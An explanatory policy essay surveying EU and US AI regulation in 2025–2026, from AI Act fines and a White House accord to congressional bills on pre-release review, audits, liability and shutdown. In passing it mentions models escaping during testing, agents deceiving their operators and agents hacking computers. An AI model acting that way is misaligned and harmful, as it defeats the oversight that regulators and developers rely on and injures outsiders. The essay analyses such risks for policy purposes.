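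The Act combines broad duties with a more detailed code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may use the code to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to the company.

Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is higher, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose them. For a company with $50bn in revenue, the maximum is $1.5bn, enough to influence its decisions even when it is racing competitors. European rules therefore come closest to a binding minimum, at least for companies that want European customers. They do not require approval before release, so officials may learn about a danger only once the model is on sale. The duties also apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover an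 experimental model that its developer never releases.

### Voluntary measures in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 addresses the government's lack of information about dangerous abilities. MeriTalk reports that it directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework to require licensing or approval. This access could give defenders a head start, but the developers with most to hide can decline, and a careful developer still loses time to rivals that don't take part.

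Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed its export controls on Fable 5. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. The voluntary framework gave them no power to act on what they learned.

The accord of 29 September is mostly about management. A board committee at each company should receive the results of internal checks and outside audits and make sure that problems are fixed. This could reduce the information gap between a company's engineers and its directors, and some directors might stop a reckless test if they knew about it. The public gains less, because the reports go to the committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

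Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of appointing about ten people to watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. Until then, if a signatory cut its safety staff to overtake a rival, its main legal risk would be that a court might treat the broken public promise as deception.

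### The main bills in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, developers could release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

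This is a form of staged approval for dangerous abilities, where testing before release works best. It would also hold rival developers to the same minimum standard on those risks. Its success would depend on whether the agency had the staff to meet the review deadline, because a developer could release its model if the government missed it. The meaning of "substantial" would also matter, because developers update models almost weekly. A broad reading could delay routine repairs by a month, and a narrow one could let a dangerous model through as a series of small updates. The bill doesn't cover fraud or harm to users, and a review before release would come too late to prevent a model from escaping during testing.

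The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, comes closer to covering such escapes. Crowell & Moring report that it would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act therefore addresses the information gap and gives officials a way to act on what they learn, but they could use the emergency power only once a catastrophic risk was imminent.

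The bill's effect on state law is still in dispute. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The reworked version would be enough to relieve a race, because that requires only a national minimum. Overriding all state laws would also stop states from correcting a federal mistake.

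Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and override state AI laws. The general design duty resembles negligence law, with the advantage that officials could enforce it before a disaster, without having to identify victims or prove their losses. The negotiators had not settled who would test the models, and as of September they had published no text.

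Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal relies more on detailed federal standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Government experts would likely assess weapons risks, while outside testers would likely examine whether agents deceive their operators. Testing throughout a model's life would suit harms that appear after release better than a single 30-day review. However, the proposal is a set of principles and does not yet say how the government would enforce them.

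Other bills address harm to outsiders directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into computers. Clearer grounds for suing would help companies in Hugging Face's position, but a developer with few assets would still be unable to pay. Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. Faster shutdown limits the damage a harmful system can do, which strengthens the case for allowing early releases. However, companies cannot shut down open-weight copies running on other people's computers.

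The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place and bar the release of superintelligence. It would stop the race among American developers, though not abroad. Its definition of superintelligence could cover too much or too little. The criteria include the abilities to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. If either were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already use, but if a model had to meet every criterion, a developer could avoid the ban by making sure its model failed one.

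Congress has not settled on any of these approaches. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules.

Public money for safety work gets much less attention than duties on developers. California's law provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could give university researchers computing power, but only if the state budgets for it. In Congress, a bill by Senator Todd Young would write the federal AI standards centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Those standards would be a public good that developers, auditors and state regulators could all use.
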